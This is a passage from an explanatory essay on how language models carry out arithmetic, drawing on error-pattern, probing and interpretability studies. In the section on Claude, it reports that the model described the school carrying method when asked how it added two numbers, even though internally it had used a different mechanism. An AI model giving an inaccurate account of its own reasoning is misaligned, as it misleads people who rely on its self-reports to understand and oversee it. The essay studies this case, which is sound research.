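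Close carries and misalignments together explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. A graph of accuracy against length would show a decline for all three models, but not that different steps had failed.

Digits that were off by one appeared next to close carries much more often than next to any other column sum. Only about 20% of columns are close carries, so the errors would have been spread much more widely if slips affected every column or every carry equally. This result extends the finding on Qwen3-4B to larger models, although Bie and colleagues could not examine those models' activations.

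Bie and colleagues then asked whether a model fails on each close carry independently. They assumed that it gets each one wrong with probability p and makes no other mistakes. Accuracy on a sum with n close carries is then (1 − p)^n, which is the formula for independent steps if only close carries count as steps. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and set p for each model so that the formula matched its accuracy. Because this guaranteed the match in accuracy, they tested the formula by looking at where the first mistake occurred. Under the same assumptions, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first failure should be p(1 − p)^i.

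The observed positions were often close to this prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. But several models failed at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts. An estimator might be more accurate there because fewer columns remain to the right, so its estimate depends on fewer digits.

Hou and colleagues found that each operation became less reliable as the whole string grew. The new result from Bie and colleagues is compatible with this, because they compared positions within sums of similar length. It is evidence against the idea that models simply become less accurate as they write, at least for this kind of mistake.

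Errors that are independent between positions can still be systematic. A model that always fails when the potential is between 0.99 and 1, and never otherwise, could produce much the same pattern, because such cases are scattered almost independently through sums of random digits. As with the incomplete codebook, only repeated attempts at the same sum would distinguish these consistent failures from random errors, but Bie and colleagues tried each sum once per model.

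### How tokens shape the errors

Misalignment errors depend on how a model's tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models typically shifted it by one. GPT-4o's tokens contain up to three digits, and Claude's appear to as well. Gemma uses one token per digit, and Gemini seems to do the same. In each case, the most common shift is the length of one full token.

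Tokens also affect how GPT-5's accuracy varies with length. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it tends to do better with 60 digits than with 58 or 59. The difference was clearest on long numbers.

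Neither the number of digits nor the expected number of close carries can explain this, because both are higher at 60 digits than at 58. The overall decline may still come from the growing number of columns, but part of the error rate depends on something other than the number of steps in the school method. A test of only a few lengths, such as 10, 20 and 30 digits, could easily miss this, because those lengths leave one, two and no digits over when grouped in threes. Bie and colleagues' curve averages over ten neighbouring lengths, which smooths the pattern away.

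GPT-5 may still be using an algorithm despite its uneven profile. A model could add numbers in blocks of three digits instead of digit by digit, and have trouble aligning the blocks when one is shorter. The number of blocks and whether one is short would then be better measures of difficulty than the number of digits. Misalignment may also help explain why Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, since their theory is about small errors that build up, and shifting an entire number is a single large error.

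In small networks trained only on arithmetic, accuracy can depend heavily on lining up the digits by column. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers on sums of up to five digits and compared ways of giving the network each digit's position. All of the networks were perfect on the lengths in their training data. A network given each digit's absolute position got none of the 10-digit sums right, while one given the distances between digits got 99.9% right. The second network's accuracy was still 97.2% at 15 digits but fell to 21.3% at 20. The 10-digit sums required the same carries from both networks, so the first network's failure doesn't show how hard carrying is.

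In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had already linked a strange pattern of mistakes to the way numbers are split into tokens. They asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers with seven to nine digits, and it got 75.6% of the sums right without commas and 97.8% with them. The tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but commas force it to group the digits from the right, as 8, 302 and 080.

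When the numbers had no commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right if the answer had more digits than either addend. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first tokens of the addends are 830 and 352, which add up to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry. The first token of the answer holds only three of these four digits, so the model has to write the fourth at the start of the next token.

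Singh and Strouse called the pattern "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm", as opposed to loose matching with similar problems. That inference is reasonable, since a mistake that always occurs in the same place suggests a fixed procedure. But a correct procedure with occasional slips would sometimes get the fourth digit right, so this one looks more like a rule that works when the tokens of the answer line up with those of the addends. The wrong digits were off by one only slightly more often than by other amounts, so a misjudged carry can't be the main cause.

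They also found no clear relation between accuracy and the number of carries. This is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 did not carry at all, because with commas the model made only 25 mistakes on 1,300 sums, which leaves little room for a trend, and because an estimator would be sensitive to close carries rather than to carries in general. Of those 25 mistakes, 24 were off by one and fell on the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token would arrive at that digit, so these errors resemble the ones that Llama 3 later made at the borders between its tokens.

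### Multiplication errors look different

Close carries can also cause mistakes in multiplication, since written multiplication includes addition. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes three broad types of mistakes that small finetuned models made on 4-digit products. One type was a wrong carry in an addition step where the column adds up to 9 or 10.

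Wen and colleagues' formula for addition no longer works when models multiply without written steps. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 products, from 1 × 1 digit to 3 × 4 digits. For Qwen3.5-2B on 2 × 2-digit products, the formula's best fit had an R² of −1.74, which means it predicted worse than a flat line at the average error rate. The errors showed no clear peaks near whole-number potentials.

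The fit may be poor partly because potentials are much larger in multiplication. When we add three numbers, the potential always stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column of the school method contains two products of 81, which add up to 170 with the 8 carried from the units, so the potential into the hundreds is about 17. A model would have to estimate such a number very precisely to get the carry right. The poor fit therefore doesn't show that the model ignores carries. In fact, accuracy was highest on products without carries and lowest on those with more than two, except at 3 × 4 digits, where too few products had no carries.

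When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the right one, meaning both were even or both were odd. This happened in 92.7% of 3,542 errors. Random wrong digits would match in parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, which changes the parity.

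To get the parity of the tens digit right consistently, a model has to combine information from all four digits of the problem rather than rely on a superficial feature. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, the tens digit comes from adding 3 × 8 = 24, 7 × 4 = 28 and the 5 carried from 7 × 8 = 56. The sum is 57, so the digit is 7, which is odd because 24 and 28 are even and 5 is odd. Qwen3.5-2B must therefore have calculated something about the tens column even when it wrote the wrong digit.

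This is hard to explain as occasional slips in the school method, because forgetting a carry of 1 or 3 would change the parity, as would a column sum that was off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a number's parity more reliably than the exact digit. They did not examine its activations, so this remains a hypothesis.

The pattern also differs between models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
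|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma preserved parity only at chance level, but they also solved far fewer problems, so they may have been guessing on most of the larger products. Low accuracy alone does not remove the effect. On 3 × 3-digit products, Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% and still got the parity right in 91% of its wrong hundreds digits. In the clearest comparison, the smaller Qwen3.5 model was slightly more accurate than the larger one but preserved parity much less often, so models with similar accuracy can make quite different errors.

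## What do models compute inside when they get the answer right?

Different procedures can produce the same wrong digits, so even a detailed record of a model's mistakes may not show which procedure it uses. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the procedure inside the network.

### Reading a value and changing it

To find out what activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some value, such as a carry, from the activations alone. If the probe is accurate on new problems, the activations contain information about that value, but the model may never use it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model on word problems about quantities that depend on one another. Before the model had read the question, a probe could predict which quantities depended on which, including some that the answer did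 not require. A probe can also do part of the computation itself. If the activations contain a 7 and a 9, a flexible enough probe could learn to multiply them, and we would wrongly conclude that the model had computed 63.

A causal intervention avoids this problem by changing the activations and observing the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran a model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They then ran the first problem again, but replaced the output of one component with its output on the second. They measured the effect as

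effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

P is the probability of an answer before the replacement, and P\* is the probability after it. If the replacement halves the probability of 158 and doubles the probability of 38, the effect is 1. If the model doesn't use the component for this problem, the effect is close to zero.

A large effect shows that a component matters, but not what it computes, since damaging almost any important part of a network will cause errors. The evidence is stronger when an intervention changes the answer in a specific way that the proposed algorithm predicts. For example, when Baeumel and colleagues swapped in a tens digit from a sum with a carry, the hundreds digit tended to rise by one.

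### How many steps fit into a fixed number of layers?

A network with a fixed number of layers can't use a separate layer for each step of a procedure if the number of steps can grow without limit. But a transformer may not need to, because it processes all positions in a text at the same time.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this with automata. An automaton is in one of a fixed set of states and reads symbols one at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. For example, a light is initially off and receives a series of symbols, each meaning either "press the switch" or "do nothing". We can find out whether the light is on at the end by updating its state after every symbol. We can also work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. Or we can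 count the presses and check whether the total is odd.

| Procedure | Dependent steps for 8 symbols | Dependent steps for 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Update the state after each symbol | 8 | 1,024 |
| Combine neighbouring symbols in pairs | 3 | 10 |
| Count the presses, then check whether the total is odd | 2 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. They prove that a transformer can simulate any automaton by combining symbols in pairs, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For a large class of automata, which they call solvable, the number of layers need not grow with length, although some layers may have to become wider. The light switch takes a single layer, in which attention adds up the presses and the second step checks whether the total is odd.

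The exceptions include automata that track how five objects have been rearranged. No fixed number of layers is enough for these at every length, unless two classes of circuits that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. This result also assumes that the network's width grows at most polynomially with the length, and its numerical precision at most logarithmically.

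These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. The researchers do not claim that these networks work the same way as the ones constructed in their proofs, and they looked inside only a few of them.

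The network trained on the light switch became less accurate when the share of presses in a sequence moved away from one half, the average in training, even though the sequences took just as many steps to work through one by one. Liu and colleagues think the network probably counts the presses and has learned which totals are odd only for the totals it saw in training. A sequence of 100 random symbols almost always contains between 35 and 65 presses, so a total of 80 would be new to the network. If they are right, the network had learned an algorithm but failed when an intermediate value, the total number of presses, was unfamiliar. Someone who saw only the errors might conclude that it had learned no algorithm, because the errors depended on familiarity rather than the number of steps.

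### When the layers run out

How long a problem can a network of a given depth handle? Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give an explicit number of layers for recognising any regular language, a task equivalent to running an automaton with a yes-or-no answer. For n symbols, the construction needs

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with 32 layers can therefore process about 64 symbols in this way, and one with 80 layers about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.

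The second task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, which resembles following a chain of logical implications. The construction uses 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. But it also adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, about two million for 128 points, and uses attention that can look ahead in the text, which ordinary language models don't have. Both proofs also assume an idealised attention step that looks only at the tokens with the highest score.

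Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the longest sequence on which the best network of each depth still reached 95% accuracy, and found that

layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

fitted the results well (r² = 0.93). According to this line, 12 layers are enough for about 55 symbols and 24 layers for about 310. Making the network wider helped far less, since doubling the width added only about seven symbols.

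These networks can't have memorised the answers, because 60 possible symbols make 60⁵⁰ sequences of length 50. Yet they fail beyond a certain length, much like the finetuned GPT-3 that Dziri and colleagues tested. Accuracy that collapses at a certain problem size is therefore compatible with a systematic procedure that needs more layers than the network has. Merrill and Sabharwal measured accuracy rather than activations, so the match with their theory suggests that the networks use a procedure like the one in their proof but doesn't establish it.

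### What theory doesn't rule out

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, in which the answer to one lookup determines the next. For example, a prompt might list the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, then ask for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer has to search both lists at once. It can find John's mother, but her name isn't available in time to look up her profession, so the layer would have to pass on the whole second list in compressed form.

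That takes n log₂ n bits. A layer whose attention has H parallel parts, or heads, which each pass on d numbers with p bits of precision, can carry at most H(d + 1)p bits from the list. If this is less than n log₂ n, then

chance of a wrong answer ≥ (n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

averaged over random lists. For a layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each and 16 bits of precision, the limit is 66,048 bits. With 10,000 people, the second list contains about 133,000 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time.

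A second layer could look up the profession after the first has found the mother, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't work for more than one layer. So this theorem has little bearing on language models with dozens of layers. For those models, they show that if a widely believed conjecture about computer memory is true, transformers can't reliably solve certain general problems once the prompts are large enough. One such problem is working out the output of any given circuit of logical or arithmetic operations.

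Peng and colleagues think this result largely explains the failures that Dziri and colleagues found. I doubt it explains the multiplication failures. Multiplication is one particular circuit problem, and circuits of a fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if they are wide enough, so the result doesn't rule out transformers multiplying. It also doesn't establish how large a prompt has to be before a transformer fails, and the 2023 models already failed on 4-digit numbers.

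Together, the theorems weaken both readings of a difficulty profile. A network can compute the right function exactly, up to some problem size, with an amount of computation that grows much more slowly than the textbook algorithm's. A network whose errors don't rise with the textbook algorithm's step count may therefore be using a shortcut, and errors that do rise with it may have another cause.

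### Arithmetic by many rough rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models solve short arithmetic problems, with Llama 3 8B as their main example. The problems used the four basic operations on numbers that fit into a single token, which for Llama means numbers up to 1,000. The researchers' interventions pointed to a small part of the network, where a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the second step (the MLP) of the middle and later layers turns them into an answer. When they replaced everything outside this part with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the correct answer.

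They then examined individual neurons, the single numbers a layer computes on the way to its output. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to calculate correctly. Most of these responded to simple patterns. One neuron was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to only one of the numbers in the problem, for example when the first number was even.

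Several such rules together can find an answer that none could find alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 165, and a third boosts results that end in 8. The only result that all three boost is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

To test whether the model uses these rules, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Switching off several relevant types at once did much more damage. This is good causal evidence that the neurons matter for the problems that match their patterns. The labels are less certain, since the researchers chose the types by looking at activation patterns and counted a neuron as a match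 if the overlap exceeded 60%.

The heuristics also explain why counting steps would be of little use here, since they don't form a sequence that grows longer on harder problems. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the result may depend on how numbers are split into tokens, because a model that takes in 226 as one token doesn't receive its digits separately. A model with one token per digit might do something closer to written addition.

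### Addition on a dial

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in similar models quite differently. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds as it moves forward. The position along the helix gives the number's approximate size, and the windings work like dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers.

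To add two numbers on a dial, we add their angles. On the dial with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Their angles add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial with 100 positions, the sum ends at 95. This method doesn't carry between columns, so 36 + 59 takes no more work than 31 + 58, although only 36 + 59 needs a carry in the school method.

In one model, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with values calculated from the helix, which preserved much of the model's performance. At some layers, the helix fitted with nine parameters did better than a general statistical summary with 27.

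Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features of this kind, which earlier studies had also found, are only part of a larger set of heuristic rules. Their account is compatible with the view that the models run an algorithm, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 could get its information from the dial with ten positions. Looking inside a model therefore doesn't necessarily yield a single description of its procedure. On both accounts, though, none of these models adds column by column.

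### What Claude does and what it reports

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a similar calculation in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit, 5. The two paths come together late in the network and produce 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is correct but is not how Claude had added the numbers. It presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned separately to do addition because training rewarded right answers. A model's account of its own method is therefore even weaker evidence than the accounts Siegler collected from children, which at least matched the children's solution times.

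Claude's mistakes could also make it look as if it uses the method taught in school. Suppose the first path estimates the sum at 92. The nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. But if the estimate is 89, the nearest is 85, which is ten too low. Someone using the school method would give the same answer if they forgot to carry the 1.

### Systematic procedures in small networks

Other researchers have found procedures closer to a textbook's, mostly in small networks trained on a single task. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer network that adds 5-digit numbers. It works on all columns in parallel, adding the two digits in each and checking whether the column to the right produces a carry. Its method for handling columns that add up to 9 is limited. The network is almost always correct, but this limitation makes it fail on rare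 sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry has to travel through several columns.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a six-layer network trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a given end point. The network starts at the end point and moves one step towards the root in each successive layer. This is backward chaining, a standard method in logic and planning, but the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take. For longer paths, it also works on separate pieces of the tree in parallel and joins them. A change in the error rate at a certain path length would reveal the limit on steps but not the method the network uses.

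Multiplication offers the clearest comparison between a network that learned a procedure and one that didn't. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai and colleagues trained a small network to multiply 4-digit numbers with written steps, then gradually removed the steps until it answered directly. This network learned to multiply, but one trained only on problems and answers did not. Inside the successful network, attention stores products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieves them to compute later digits of the answer. The other network never learned to combine the distant digits that the middle of the answer depends on.

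Bai and colleagues conclude that the usual training method is at fault, since a network of the same kind can represent the solution. We therefore can't infer a limit on what transformers can learn from the experiments by Dziri and colleagues, in which finetuned models failed on longer products. Those failures show only what the models learned from their finetuning examples.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that the distant connections are a product of how we write numbers. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to carry it out. This is evidence that the difficulty of multiplication depends on the layout as well as the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about language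 models, because they receive digits in a single line of text.

### Planning before the first written step

The word problems that Ye and colleagues used are closer to the tasks people give language models. Each problem describes quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom, and defines some in terms of others. The sentences come in random order, and many are irrelevant. All numbers are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The written solution calculates the necessary quantities one by one.

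The researchers trained a 12-layer network from scratch on problems that took up to 15 operations, then tested it on new ones.

| Operations | Accuracy | Expected if each operation failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| 21 | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| 22 | 84.0% | 98.7% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 98.6% |

Accuracy falls much faster than a constant error rate per operation would predict, but the network still solved three quarters of problems with 23 operations. It could not have memorised the solution patterns, because there are billions of possible ones. Its correct solutions also contained almost no unnecessary calculations, although nothing in the text marks which quantities are necessary. From the fall in accuracy alone, we might have inferred, as with the finetuned GPT-3, that the network had learned something specific to the sizes in its training data.

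The full version of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that at the end of the question, before the network had written anything, a probe identified with at least 94% accuracy which quantities the answer required. During the solution, other probes identified which quantities the network had already computed and which it could compute next. Probes on a network with random weights did much worse, so the information came mainly from training rather than from the probes.

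The probes also helped explain the errors. When predicting whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to be calculated, a probe was normally right about 98% of the time or more. For the first quantity that a wrong solution introduced too early or without need, it was right only 40% to 61% of the time. In the other cases, the network's activations already represented the quantity as the proper next step. Ye and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from faulty planning inside the network rather than from randomness in picking tokens.

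More layers improved the planning. Averaged over all tests, a 20-layer network got 94.0% of problems right, compared with 68.6% for a 4-layer network with about twice as many parameters. In the deeper networks, later layers were better at identifying necessary quantities many steps away from the question. This suggests the network works backwards from the question, layer by layer, as the tree-search network does.

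This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't prove that the network uses the plan. The network probably does, because errors in the plan match errors in the text, and there would be no reason for them to occur at the same points if the network ignored the plan. It would be more convincing if an intervention marked an unnecessary quantity as necessary and the network then calculated it.

### Profile and mechanism compared

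Not all of these studies measured how errors vary with difficulty. For the addition helix and for Claude, the second column of the table gives the error profile we would expect from the mechanism.

| Case | What the profile alone suggests | What researchers found inside | Was the suggestion right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic in Llama 3 (Nikankin and colleagues) | Mostly correct with scattered errors, so an algorithm with slips | Many independent rough rules | No |
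| Addition on a helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | No extra errors on sums with carries, so remembered answers | Adding angles on several dials | No |
| 36 + 59 in Claude (Lindsey and colleagues) | Occasional answers off by ten, so the school method with forgotten carries | An estimate of the size combined with the last digit | No |
| 5-digit addition in one layer (Quirke and Barez) | Errors only on long chains of carries, so the school method with slips | Columns and carries, but carries travel only a limited distance | Partly |
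| Paths through a tree (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Trouble beyond a certain path length, so no general method | Backward chaining, limited by the number of layers | No |
| 4-digit products (Bai and colleagues) | One network succeeds and the other fails, so only the first learned a procedure | Stored partial products in the first network only | Yes |
| Word problems (Ye and colleagues) | A steep fall beyond the training sizes, so patterns tied to those sizes | A plan of the necessary quantities, with errors in the plan | Probably not |

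The error profile makes rough rules look like an algorithm, and it makes a systematic procedure with a limited range look like the lack of one. It is most useful for the multiplication networks, where researchers compared two networks trained differently. Even there, it shows only that one of them learned a procedure, not that the procedure stores partial products.

We shouldn't turn the table into a success rate, because researchers choose cases they expect to be able to analyze, and surprising mechanisms are more likely to attract attention. The suggestions in the second column are also the simplest ones. For instance, a researcher who compared sums of equal length with different carry chains could have worked out much of what Quirke and Barez found without looking inside the model.

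### Larger models and written reasoning

Most of these cases involve small networks or problems that a model can solve in one forward pass. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of heuristics in Llama 3 70B, so the result isn't limited to small models, but the problems were just as short. None of the circuits described here accounts for answers that a model reaches after writing thousands of tokens.

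*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied QwQ-32B on renamed blocks-world problems. As the model reasoned, its internal representations of the renamed actions came to reflect what the actions do rather than their names. Inserting representations from successful solutions into other attempts raised accuracy. This is causal evidence that the model builds useful representations as it reasons, but it doesn't identify the procedure that chooses each move.

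In a long chain of thought, the written procedure can also differ in kind from the mechanism that produces each line. A model could write out long multiplication correctly while doing each small addition by a set of rough rules. Researchers can test whether the model uses what it has written without access to its weights. For example, in a written solution of 7 × 49, they can change the result of 7 × 9 from 63 to 64 and let the model continue. If the model is following the written method, it should answer 344. If it still answers 343, it either got the product in some other way or noticed the change and corrected it.
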